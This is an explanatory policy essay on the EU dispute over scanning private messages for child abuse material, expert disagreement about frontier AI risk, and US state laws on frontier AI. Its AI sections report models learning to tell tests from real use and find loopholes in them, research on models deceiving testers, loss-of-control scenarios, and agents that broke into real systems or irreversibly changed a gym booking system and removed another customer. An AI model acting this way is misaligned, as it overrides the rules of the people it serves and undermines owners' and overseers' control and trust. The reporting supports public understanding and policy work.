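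### How a minority of governments can block a text

The Council could not agree on a position for another two years because of its voting rule. A text passes if at least 15 of the 27 governments vote for it and they represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population of about 450 million. Thirteen governments can block it, as can four or more that represent over 35 percent of the population, about 158 million people. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

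The line-ups below are hypothetical, with rounded population shares.

| Governments that do not vote in favour | Number | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Czechia, Austria | 5 | 19% | Passes |
| The same five and Germany | 6 | 38% | Fails |
| Germany, France, Italy | 3 | 47% | Passes, because blocking by population takes four governments |
| The 13 least populous countries | 13 | 10% | Fails, with only 14 in favour |

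Germany cannot block a text alone, but opponents without it need several other large countries or a great many small ones.

The Council presidency rotates among the governments every six months, and each presidency tried a new draft. In June 2024 Belgium cancelled a vote on a draft that would have stopped users who refused scanning from sending pictures and links. Hungary's draft, which limited mandatory scanning to known abuse images, also failed. The Dutch government declined to support it after its intelligence service, the AIVD, warned that scanning software on every phone would be a security risk. In early 2025 Poland proposed dropping mandatory scanning, but the governments that wanted it refused to agree.

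Denmark brought mandatory scanning back in July 2025 and planned a vote for 14 October. On 8 October Germany announced that it would not support the text, and at the end of the month Denmark dropped mandatory scanning. On 26 November the governments finally agreed on a position. It would let companies keep scanning voluntarily, now under a permanent law, and nobody could order them to scan.

The position pleased few of the people who had wanted the law. Children's rights groups said that keeping the current system would not match the scale of the problem, according to Digital Watch's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law*. Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible, called it "a compromise of a compromise of a compromise" in TechRadar's *Chat Control* and said he preferred Parliament's position. Alexandersson (2026), a Swedish campaigner against the law, wrote in *Chat Control 2*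 that a majority of governments apparently still favoured mandatory scanning in October 2026, but the Council's rule requires more than a simple majority.

### The exemption lapses and returns

The trilogues began on 9 December 2025, less than four months before the temporary exemption expired. The Commission therefore proposed to extend the exemption until April 2028. In EDRi's *We say no to Big Tech mass snooping on our messages!* (2026), opponents reminded MEPs that Parliament had already accepted one extension and had said that the exemption would then "elapse permanently".

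In March 2026, Parliament refused by one vote to let companies use software to assess private pictures and texts that nobody had yet confirmed as abuse, according to Patrick Breyer, a former member who campaigns against scanning, quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). On 26 March, it rejected what remained of the proposal by 311 votes to 228, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. Some of the 311 may have thought the amended text allowed too little scanning, so the vote does not measure opposition to scanning itself. The exemption lapsed after 3 April.

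It is unclear how much the lapse changed in practice. Meister reports that some large companies kept scanning after it became illegal, and Google had publicly reaffirmed its commitment to doing so.

In June, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, asked the governments to approve the extension that Parliament had rejected. Diplomats told *Politico* that this was "without precedent". The Council adopted the extension as its position on 2 July and sent it back to Parliament for a second reading. At first reading a proposal needs a majority of the votes cast, but at second reading Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, to reject or amend the Council's text.

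On 9 July, members voted 314 to 276 to reject the extension, with 17 abstentions, but the rejection did not pass. Opponents had won in March with 311 votes. An amendment to limit scanning to suspects whom a judge had identified also failed, although members supported it by 322 to 255.

Members did exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from the exemption. Breyer called this symbolic, since companies do not scan those messages anyway. But the exclusion denies legal cover to any company that might want to start scanning on its users' phones. The governments accepted the change, and the exemption now runs until 3 April 2028. According to Alexandersson, companies that use the exemption must publish their error rates and false-positive counts from February 2027. Those figures could replace some of the assumptions in the dispute about how many innocent people scanners flag.

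### The child-protection organisations' evidence

In February 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation and 108 other organisations asked for a strong permanent regulation (IWF, 2026). As the exemption neared expiry, 247 organisations protested. IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework* (2026), published two days before the lapse, predicted "consequences that will be felt from day one".

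These organisations have expertise that cryptographers lack. In 2025 the Foundation's analysts confirmed about 312,000 reports of abuse material, a record and 7 percent more than the year before. They also found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, up from 13 in 2024. A joint letter that November, IWF (2024), cited a study of sexual recordings that abusers had obtained from children aged three to six through the children's own devices.

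Such figures show that the problem is large and growing, but most of them provide little evidence about whether scanning private messages would reduce it. Many of the Foundation's reports concern public web pages, and the Council and Parliament disagree much less about searching those.

The best evidence on private messages comes from an earlier gap in the law. In December 2020, a change in EU law brought messaging services under the privacy rules before any exemption for scanning existed, and Facebook stopped scanning its European users' messages. Over the next 18 weeks, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 58 percent fewer EU-related reports. The drop came so soon after Facebook stopped scanning that little else could explain it.

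In 2024 Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 206,000 such reports from the National Center and judged about half to be relevant under criminal law. Opponents of scanning cite the 99,000 that were not, while supporters can point out that the other 106,000 gave the police leads they might not otherwise have had. Neither number measures how many children the police protected.

The scientists' letter of July 2023 claimed that, in practice, user complaints lead to the discovery of new abuse material and AI does not, but it gave no figures. Complaints work poorly when everyone in a chat is an offender or when the victim is too young to report the abuse.

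The organisations' requests differed. Ireland's Children's Rights Alliance wanted lasting rules that also balanced privacy, according to *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules* (Murphy, 2026). The joint statement of April 2026 called only for a law letting companies scan voluntarily, much less than the Commission had proposed in 2022.

### Why the talks stalled

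By June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content from the permanent regulation. Parliament had made this a condition for discussing detection at all, according to a Council document cited in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*. The French representative described the exclusion as a concession by the governments to Parliament and wanted something in return.

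Parliament worries more about privacy than the Council does, but it wants mandatory scanning orders, because each order would apply to particular suspects and need a judge's approval. The Council wants scanning to stay voluntary, which would let companies keep searching all their users' unencrypted messages. France and Hungary have insisted that voluntary scanning cover grooming. Meister reports that Italy, Poland and Austria remain critical of any scanning by companies.

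In the sixth round of talks, on 29 September, negotiators agreed only on the tasks of a new EU centre against child sexual abuse, as Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. Ireland, which held the Council presidency, had proposed that companies write "search plans" describing their technology and safeguards. The plans would cover parts of a service or, where possible, individual users. German officials did not understand what the plans were meant to be and had opposed them beforehand. The Council also feared that searching only individual suspects would reduce the amount of abuse material found.

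According to Alexandersson, the presidency afterwards reported that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments opposed orders against particular users, and others opposed orders that would lead to scanning everyone.

In November the Irish presidency considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of the political groups, according to a confidential German diplomatic cable reported in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). The presidency denied that it had contacted the leaders. The cable described most of the negotiators as unyielding, although Javier Zarzalejos, the conservative who leads them, had reached compromises with the Council that the others rejected.

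A leaked document then showed that Ireland wanted to remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. The ambassadors of the 27 governments discussed the negotiations on 2 December, and the same day the Internet Watch Foundation urged Ireland to reach agreement "without delay" (O'Keeffe 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Reuter's article that evening did not give the outcome of the meeting, and it seems not to have become public since. The next trilogue is on 8 December.

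### Blocking and passing

A proposal must pass every stage to become law, so its opponents need to win at only one. Suppose a proposal has a 70 percent chance of passing each of four stages: the Council's position, Parliament's position, the trilogue and the final votes. If the chances are independent, it has a 24 percent chance of becoming law (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

For most of the dispute, this asymmetry helped the cryptographers. They wanted encrypted messages to stay as they were, so they needed only a blocking minority in the Council or a majority in Parliament, and they eventually had both. Mandatory scanning failed even though most governments may have supported it.

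In April 2026 the same asymmetry worked against the child-protection organisations. They too were in practice defending the status quo, since companies had been scanning for years. But the scanning depended on a temporary exemption. When that expired, the organisations needed a new law to let scanning continue, and one vote in Parliament was enough to block that law.

At second reading the burden shifted again, to the opponents of scanning. They needed an absolute majority of 361 votes to reject the Council's text, and they fell 47 short. They could fairly complain that Parliament had let through a law that more of its voting members opposed than supported. But the second-reading rule is in the EU's treaties, and the governments that used it had elected majorities at home.

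Supporters of a law can also try again. If each attempt has a 24 percent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is about 67 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because a government that rejected one draft will probably reject a similar one. But proposers learn from each failure which parts to remove, and a blocking minority can disappear after one national election. Once a law passes, its opponents have to win at every stage to repeal it.

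The temporary exemption lets companies scan unencrypted messages until April 2028 even if the negotiations fail, so the governments that want broad voluntary scanning have little reason to give way soon. As that date approaches, they will need a law again and Parliament's bargaining position will improve.

### What the scientists' letters changed

Scientists wrote to the EU institutions at almost every stage. *Chatkontrolle ist der falsche Weg* reproduces the letter of July 2023, whose signatories included Ronald Rivest, Susan Landau and Matt Blaze. According to Troncoso and Preneel (2023), the letter had more than 300 signatures at first and later more than 450. CEPIS's *Open Letter Calls on Academics to Oppose EU’s Proposed Child Sexual Abuse* describes a letter about the Hungarian draft, and Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*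 describes one about the Danish draft.

| Letter | Signatories | Text it opposed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | More than 300, later more than 450 | The Commission's proposal | Parliament excludes encrypted services in November 2023 |
| 2024 | Researchers from across Europe | Hungary's narrower draft | No majority in the Council |
| September 2025 | Nearly 500 at first, from 34 countries | Denmark's draft, limited to images and links | Germany refuses its support; Denmark drops mandatory scanning |
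| November 2025 | Leading security researchers | Permanent voluntary scanning | The Council adopts it |
| December 2026 | Nearly 600 | The Council's negotiating plans | Not yet known |

The 2023 letter was the closest match to a later legislative text. It repeated the objections about evasion and false alarms from *Bugs in our Pockets*, and its signatories did not expect a reliable phone scanner within 10 to 20 years. They wrote that errors would be tolerable only if searches were limited to narrow cases where suspicion already existed. Four months later, Parliament's position required suspicion and excluded encrypted messages. But Parliament could have taken the suspicion requirement from the Council's lawyers, who had objected to searches without suspicion before the letter appeared. The exclusion of encrypted messages more likely came from the technical experts, because the lawyers' objection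 applied equally to unencrypted ones.

The letter also contained a mistake. It said that Apple had deployed client-side scanning in 2021 and withdrawn it in under two weeks, after people had manipulated the system. Apple never switched the scanner on, and it postponed the plan after four weeks. The error does not damage the main argument, but it shows that hundreds of people can sign a letter without each checking every sentence. The signatories also went beyond technical findings when they recommended, as scientists, that the EU abandon the proposal.

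Drafts after 2023 dropped the parts that the scientists had criticised most severely. Hungary's text left new images and grooming out of the mandatory searches, and Denmark's left out text and audio. The scientists still rejected each revision, because even a search limited to pictures requires a scanner on every phone.

Germany's decision of October 2025 had the clearest effect on the outcome, but its cause is harder to identify. The scientists published their letter a month earlier, when Breyer, in *‘Danger to Democracy’*, described Germany as undecided. In the same weeks, German campaigners were organising protests and Signal threatened to leave. When the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, announced the decision, she made the lawyers' argument that chat control without suspicion must be taboo in a state governed by law. Her colleagues may also have listened to the scientists, but nothing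 in her public reason shows this.

German policy since then suggests that the objection was narrower than her words implied. Meister reports that Germany has supported extensive voluntary scanning in the Council, which also searches people who are under no suspicion. On 1 December 2026 a campaign alliance wrote to Hubig, reminding her of the government's promise the year before and blaming the interior ministry for the change.

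Courts have influenced the dispute without ruling on either law. Members of Parliament and the Council's lawyers predict that judges would strike down general scanning, and Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator, says this is why Parliament has held firm. Such a prediction lets a politician oppose a child-protection measure without appearing indifferent to children.

Veto points alone do not explain why the regulation stalled. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Council and Parliament agreed on a separate directive that creates new technology-related offences and gives prosecutors more time to bring cases. The directive had to pass the same institutions under the same voting rules, but it did not require anyone to scan private messages. The regulation's opponents needed an objection that enough governments or members would accept,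 and the scientists and lawyers supplied it.

The effect of the September and November 2025 letters depended on such allies. Security researchers addressed both letters to the same governments within about ten weeks. Germany joined the opposition after the September letter, and the proposal for mandatory scanning failed. There was no blocking minority against voluntary scanning, and the governments adopted it despite the researchers' warning, reported in heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts*, that it too endangered fundamental rights.

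## What experts agree on and can demonstrate about frontier AI

The scientists who wrote to the EU about phone scanners could point to doctored pictures that anyone with the code could make. Researchers who warn governments about frontier AI can sometimes offer similar evidence, because outsiders can test some of what today's models do. But their most serious warnings concern systems that nobody has built yet.

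### Agreement about present systems, disagreement about future ones

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the closest equivalent to the National Research Council's 1996 study of encryption. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor.

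Experts' firmest findings are about existing systems. Criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in cyberattacks. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models have become better at telling a test from real use and at finding loopholes in tests, so testers may miss a dangerous ability.

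Experts agree much less about the size of one risk, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only at extreme cost. This would require systems that can undermine human control and tend to do so, and people who deploy them where they have the opportunity. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible result. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of 2025 could not cause a loss of control, and that nobody could yet reliably predict whether later ones would.

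Researchers can test whether current models deceive their testers, but they cannot experiment on a system that might exist in 2030, so they have to argue about whether the behaviour will become more dangerous as models improve. In the encryption disputes, anyone with the right card could repeat Matt Blaze's attack on the Clipper Chip. Cryptographers also had to forecast how often thieves would succeed, but they could describe step by step how a theft would work.

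### What surveys of researchers measure

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines turned this into a claim that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of extinction. The mean was about three times as high as the median because a minority gave far larger figures.

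In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that such questions treat researchers as if they could foresee the future, and that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey. They instead asked researchers what one thing worried them most. They also summarise surveys by Bao and colleagues and by the Pew Research Center. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked a much smaller group to agree or disagree with statements about AI.

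| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those contacted; 1,321 answered this question | Probability of extinction or similar | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, mid-2024 | 4,260 usable responses from 99,516 invitations | The one thing that worries you most | Malicious use 10.6%, alignment and control 4%, existential risk 3% |
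| Field, published 2025 | 111 people, 10% of those invited | Agreement with statements | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% say such risks are overstated |
| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 scientists, 8% of those invited | Risks and benefits of AI | 41% see both as high |
| Pew Research Center | 1,013 AI experts | Attitudes to AI and its regulation | Experts, like the public, want more regulation |

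The first two results are compatible. A researcher who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. In Field's survey, 77 percent of respondents agreed with one statement and 43 percent with the other, so at least a fifth agreed with both. They apparently think that the risk deserves attention and that others exaggerate it.

Low response rates make all the percentages uncertain. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and only 5.3 percent finished it. They also collected their answers two years before the agent incidents of 2026. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the 3 percent figure was about the same in universities and companies.

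Field found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. He suggests that teaching such concepts would help. But people may read this research because they are already worried, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a fellowship programme he belonged to.

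### What people signed, and who disagreed

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was about the size of the risk and recommended no particular policy.

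In October 2025 another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. Bengio and Hinton also signed the statement, but the heads of the leading companies did not. It made a clear policy recommendation but did not specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

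In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including many company leaders, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated research could speed up progress beyond "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Notebookcheck reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both companies later endorsed the statement. The company leaders have agreed to call the risk serious and to prepare for it, which is much less than agreeing to a ban.

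The best-known dissenter is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Hinton. According to Field, LeCun puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent. LeCun has argued that intelligence does not make a system want to dominate, and that engineers can build systems that pursue the goals people give them.

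In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), however, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect organisations to adopt AI slowly and think ordinary precautions, such as restricting what a system can reach, can keep it under control. Both contributed to Bengio's report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer. Officials who doubt the warnings about AI can therefore cite leading specialists, whereas officials who ignored the cryptographers on key escrow had few academic defenders of the policy to cite besides Dorothy Denning.

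### Could a conference form a consensus?

Bommasani, who also helped write the 2026 report, considers the series the best summary of the evidence but does not think its writers should also have to form a consensus. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to do this. He suggests trying a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after the conference.

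Bommasani proposes narrow topics, such as which tests of a model's abilities are sound enough for a law to rely on and how a law should decide which models it covers. An American executive order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good proxy for danger. Like the cryptographers of 1997, he wants experts to concentrate on technical questions, and he avoids asking them whether regulating AI is a good idea.

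He expects two objections. Many computer scientists think a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and he answers that NeurIPS already accepts papers on the subject. Others will say that AI researchers are too divided. He replies that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it. This answers the objection well for testing methods, but better measurement may take years to narrow the disagreement about loss of control.

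He acknowledges two problems that seem harder. AI companies help to fund NeurIPS, their employees attend in large numbers, and some hold leadership posts, though he thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this. Critics of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which he takes as his model, have also complained that its search for agreement favours expected outcomes over extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme outcomes, so a NeurIPS consensus might be sound but include little about the risk that most worries campaigners.

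### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software, and up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work.

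Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* reports that LeCun dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama" and said smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. Gary Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a critic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Software makers could confirm each flaw in their own code, but they could not tell how much people had helped the model. Anthropic could not let everyone repeat its tests without handing out the hacking tool.

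The British government's AI Security Institute was able to test Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the testers estimated would take people 20 hours. It did so in three of ten attempts. Two months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take people about half an hour. The 20-hour and half-hour figures are not directly comparable, because three successes in ten is not reliable. Still, expert assessments of AI go out of date quickly. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers could not say whether the model would succeed against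 a well-defended one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. The size of its improvement at finding flaws was less certain. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic's credits had also paid for much more searching. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

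IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* concluded from this evidence that governments should treat such models as an urgent national security risk. The British testers gave more modest advice, telling organisations to install updates promptly, control access and keep good logs. Official security advice was the quickest response, as it was after Salt Typhoon.

### Agents that broke into real systems

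The Hugging Face breach, which Senator Woo cited in Canada, began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. Hugging Face could use its own records to check what the models had done. On 24 August, one of its managers gave a technical presentation on the incidents at an event in Washington that LawAI, a research institute, helped to organise. By then, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute had also announced serious containment failures.

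Politicians responded within weeks. Senator Bernard Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their companies were losing control of their technology. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the legislators behind three state laws called the incidents "a warning shot". However, the breach was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because people could still stop the models. It showed that a model can break rules to complete a task, and that a leading company's barriers could fail. A sceptic such as Narayanan could answer that building better barriers is an ordinary engineering problem.

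The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about the breach on 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed it. The Australian government did not know then that another OpenAI agent had already entered one of its own systems. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* records that on 18 June an agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government learned of this only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November his government was planning tougher rules.

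In a smaller Australian case, an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system so that its user could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo this. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used the case to warn businesses and families that agents may take shortcuts nobody approved.

### Evidence from the companies under scrutiny

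These incidents are stronger evidence than a forecast because the owner of a system can examine what happened to it. But the owner has to know to look, and the records of the agent's actions belong to the company that runs it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concluded that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate.

Companies also have reasons both to exaggerate and to conceal. Anthropic gains customers if people believe that its model is uniquely powerful, and critics of the Mythos announcement suspected that motive. Bengio and colleagues note that developers also have incentives to withhold important information. A company's admission that its agent broke into someone else's system is more credible than its praise for a new model, because the admission invites lawsuits and regulation. But the number of such admissions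 is a poor guide to the number of incidents.

Independent reviewers only partly solve the problem. Many of the scores that Epoch AI used came from the companies' own publications. Blaze also depended on his opponent, the NSA, but others could repeat his method. The AI Security Institute published its results, but few outsiders had the model they needed to repeat the tests.

### Briefing legislators

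Campaigners have taken these arguments to politicians. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), by Leticia García Martínez of the British campaign group ControlAI, describes meetings with more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were in the House of Commons, about as many were in the House of Lords, and the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

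That record shows that politicians will meet campaigners and sign. It is weak evidence that the meetings persuaded them, because the campaign chose whom to contact, counted its own successes and had no comparison group. Suppose a group invites 1,000 legislators, 200 of whom already worry about AI. If half of the worried legislators and 5 percent of the others accept, the group holds 140 meetings. If the 100 worried legislators it met then sign, the group can report a 71 percent success rate even though the meetings changed nobody's mind.

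People who attend events about AI risk seem more worried about it than others. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50 percent, ten times the median among researchers in 2023. The organisers had slightly changed the question, and more than two years had passed, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes part of the gap to who chose to attend.

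A better test would be to pick legislators at random, offer briefings to half of them and compare the two halves' later actions, such as sponsoring bills or voting for amendments. Adam Zelizer's work with state legislators shows that researchers can measure the effects of briefings. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI risk.

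## Coalitions and laws on frontier AI

Since 2024, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill before the state enacted its law, and Congress has passed nothing. These bills can be used to test three explanations from the encryption disputes: that experts win when companies want the same outcome, when officials take the experts' side, or when the experts only need to block a law.

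AI safety advocates are in a weaker position than the cryptographers were. The cryptographers wanted the government to leave software alone, and the software industry agreed, whereas safety advocates want the government to put new duties on AI companies. Their bills therefore have to pass every stage of the legislative process, often over the opposition of the companies that would pay to comply.

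### SB 1047 and the veto

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that reached the governor covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

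Experts and officials were divided over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. So did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and nine Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi.

Anthropic tried to change the bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described his part in a December 2026 post, which the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 summarised in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He had thought a veto almost certain unless at least one large AI company supported the bill or stayed neutral, because all of them detested it. He sketched several alternative structures, discussed them with Wiener's team, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and telephoned the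 governor. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 16, six short of the two-thirds of members needed to override a veto. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. One company's cautious support did not outweigh opposition from the rest of the industry, but this does not prove Amodei wrong, because he had called one company's neutrality necessary, not sufficient.

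### What the later laws kept

Newsom asked Li and two other scholars to lead a working group on frontier AI. Its June 2025 report recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices and report incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders check companies' claims. Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, around these ideas, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

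California's SB 53 is probably the clearest case of expert advice shaping an American AI law, although the legislature dropped outside audits from the bill before passing it. The governor had commissioned the expert report, and one of the report's leaders had opposed SB 1047, so companies could not easily dismiss it as the work of safety campaigners. The National Research Council's 1996 study of encryption was similarly hard to dismiss.

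New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after its sponsors agreed to rewrite much of it to match California's law.

| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What advocates sought | A duty to prevent critical harms, a shutdown capability, audits and a new state regulator | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and audits | Safety plans, incident reports and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
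| What drafters removed | The regulator, penalties for perjury, and most of the power to seek fines before any harm occurs | The audits | The release ban; the largest fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million |
| Supporters | Hinton, Bengio, SAG-AFTRA, Elon Musk and, cautiously, Anthropic | Anthropic and the campaign group Encode | Hinton and Bengio; OpenAI and Anthropic spoke well of the final version |
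| Opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Li | Technology trade groups | Andreessen Horowitz and a political fund it helped to finance |
| Governor's reasons | Vetoed: a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, and the bill could give false reassurance | Signed: the state can protect the public while the industry grows | Signed: New York and California should share a standard while Washington lags behind |

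Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

| Law | In force | Main duties on large developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
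| RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

The pattern fits the industry hypothesis, since the bill that most large companies fought died and the bills that some of them accepted became law. But companies warmed to these bills after drafters removed the parts they disliked most, so it is hard to tell whether company support got the bills passed or whether the weakened bills would have passed without it. Illinois is the best evidence that support matters, because its law is stronger than California's and Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing it, though as Anthropic's chief executive he has an obvious reason to say so.

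### Companies on both sides

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, who was running for Congress. Anthropic has financed an opposing group. Amodei says the company has also promoted bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts that are stronger than SB 53.

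A proposal in the Massachusetts state senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with the other big companies about it.

During the escrow dispute, almost the whole software industry eventually told the American government the same thing, but legislators working on AI hear conflicting advice from companies that all claim technical expertise. This can help safety advocates, because opponents of a rule can no longer call it unworkable when a company has offered to follow it. It also gives great influence to the one large company willing to help, which put advocates in an awkward position in October 2026.

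### The states and Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, after objections from child-safety groups, musicians, state attorneys general of both parties and Republican governors, as well as AI safety groups. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws.

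Safety advocates are defending the status quo on this question, as cryptographers usually did, and deadlock in Congress has so far kept the state laws in place.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They proposed auditing the leading developers twice a year in return for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected it within hours.

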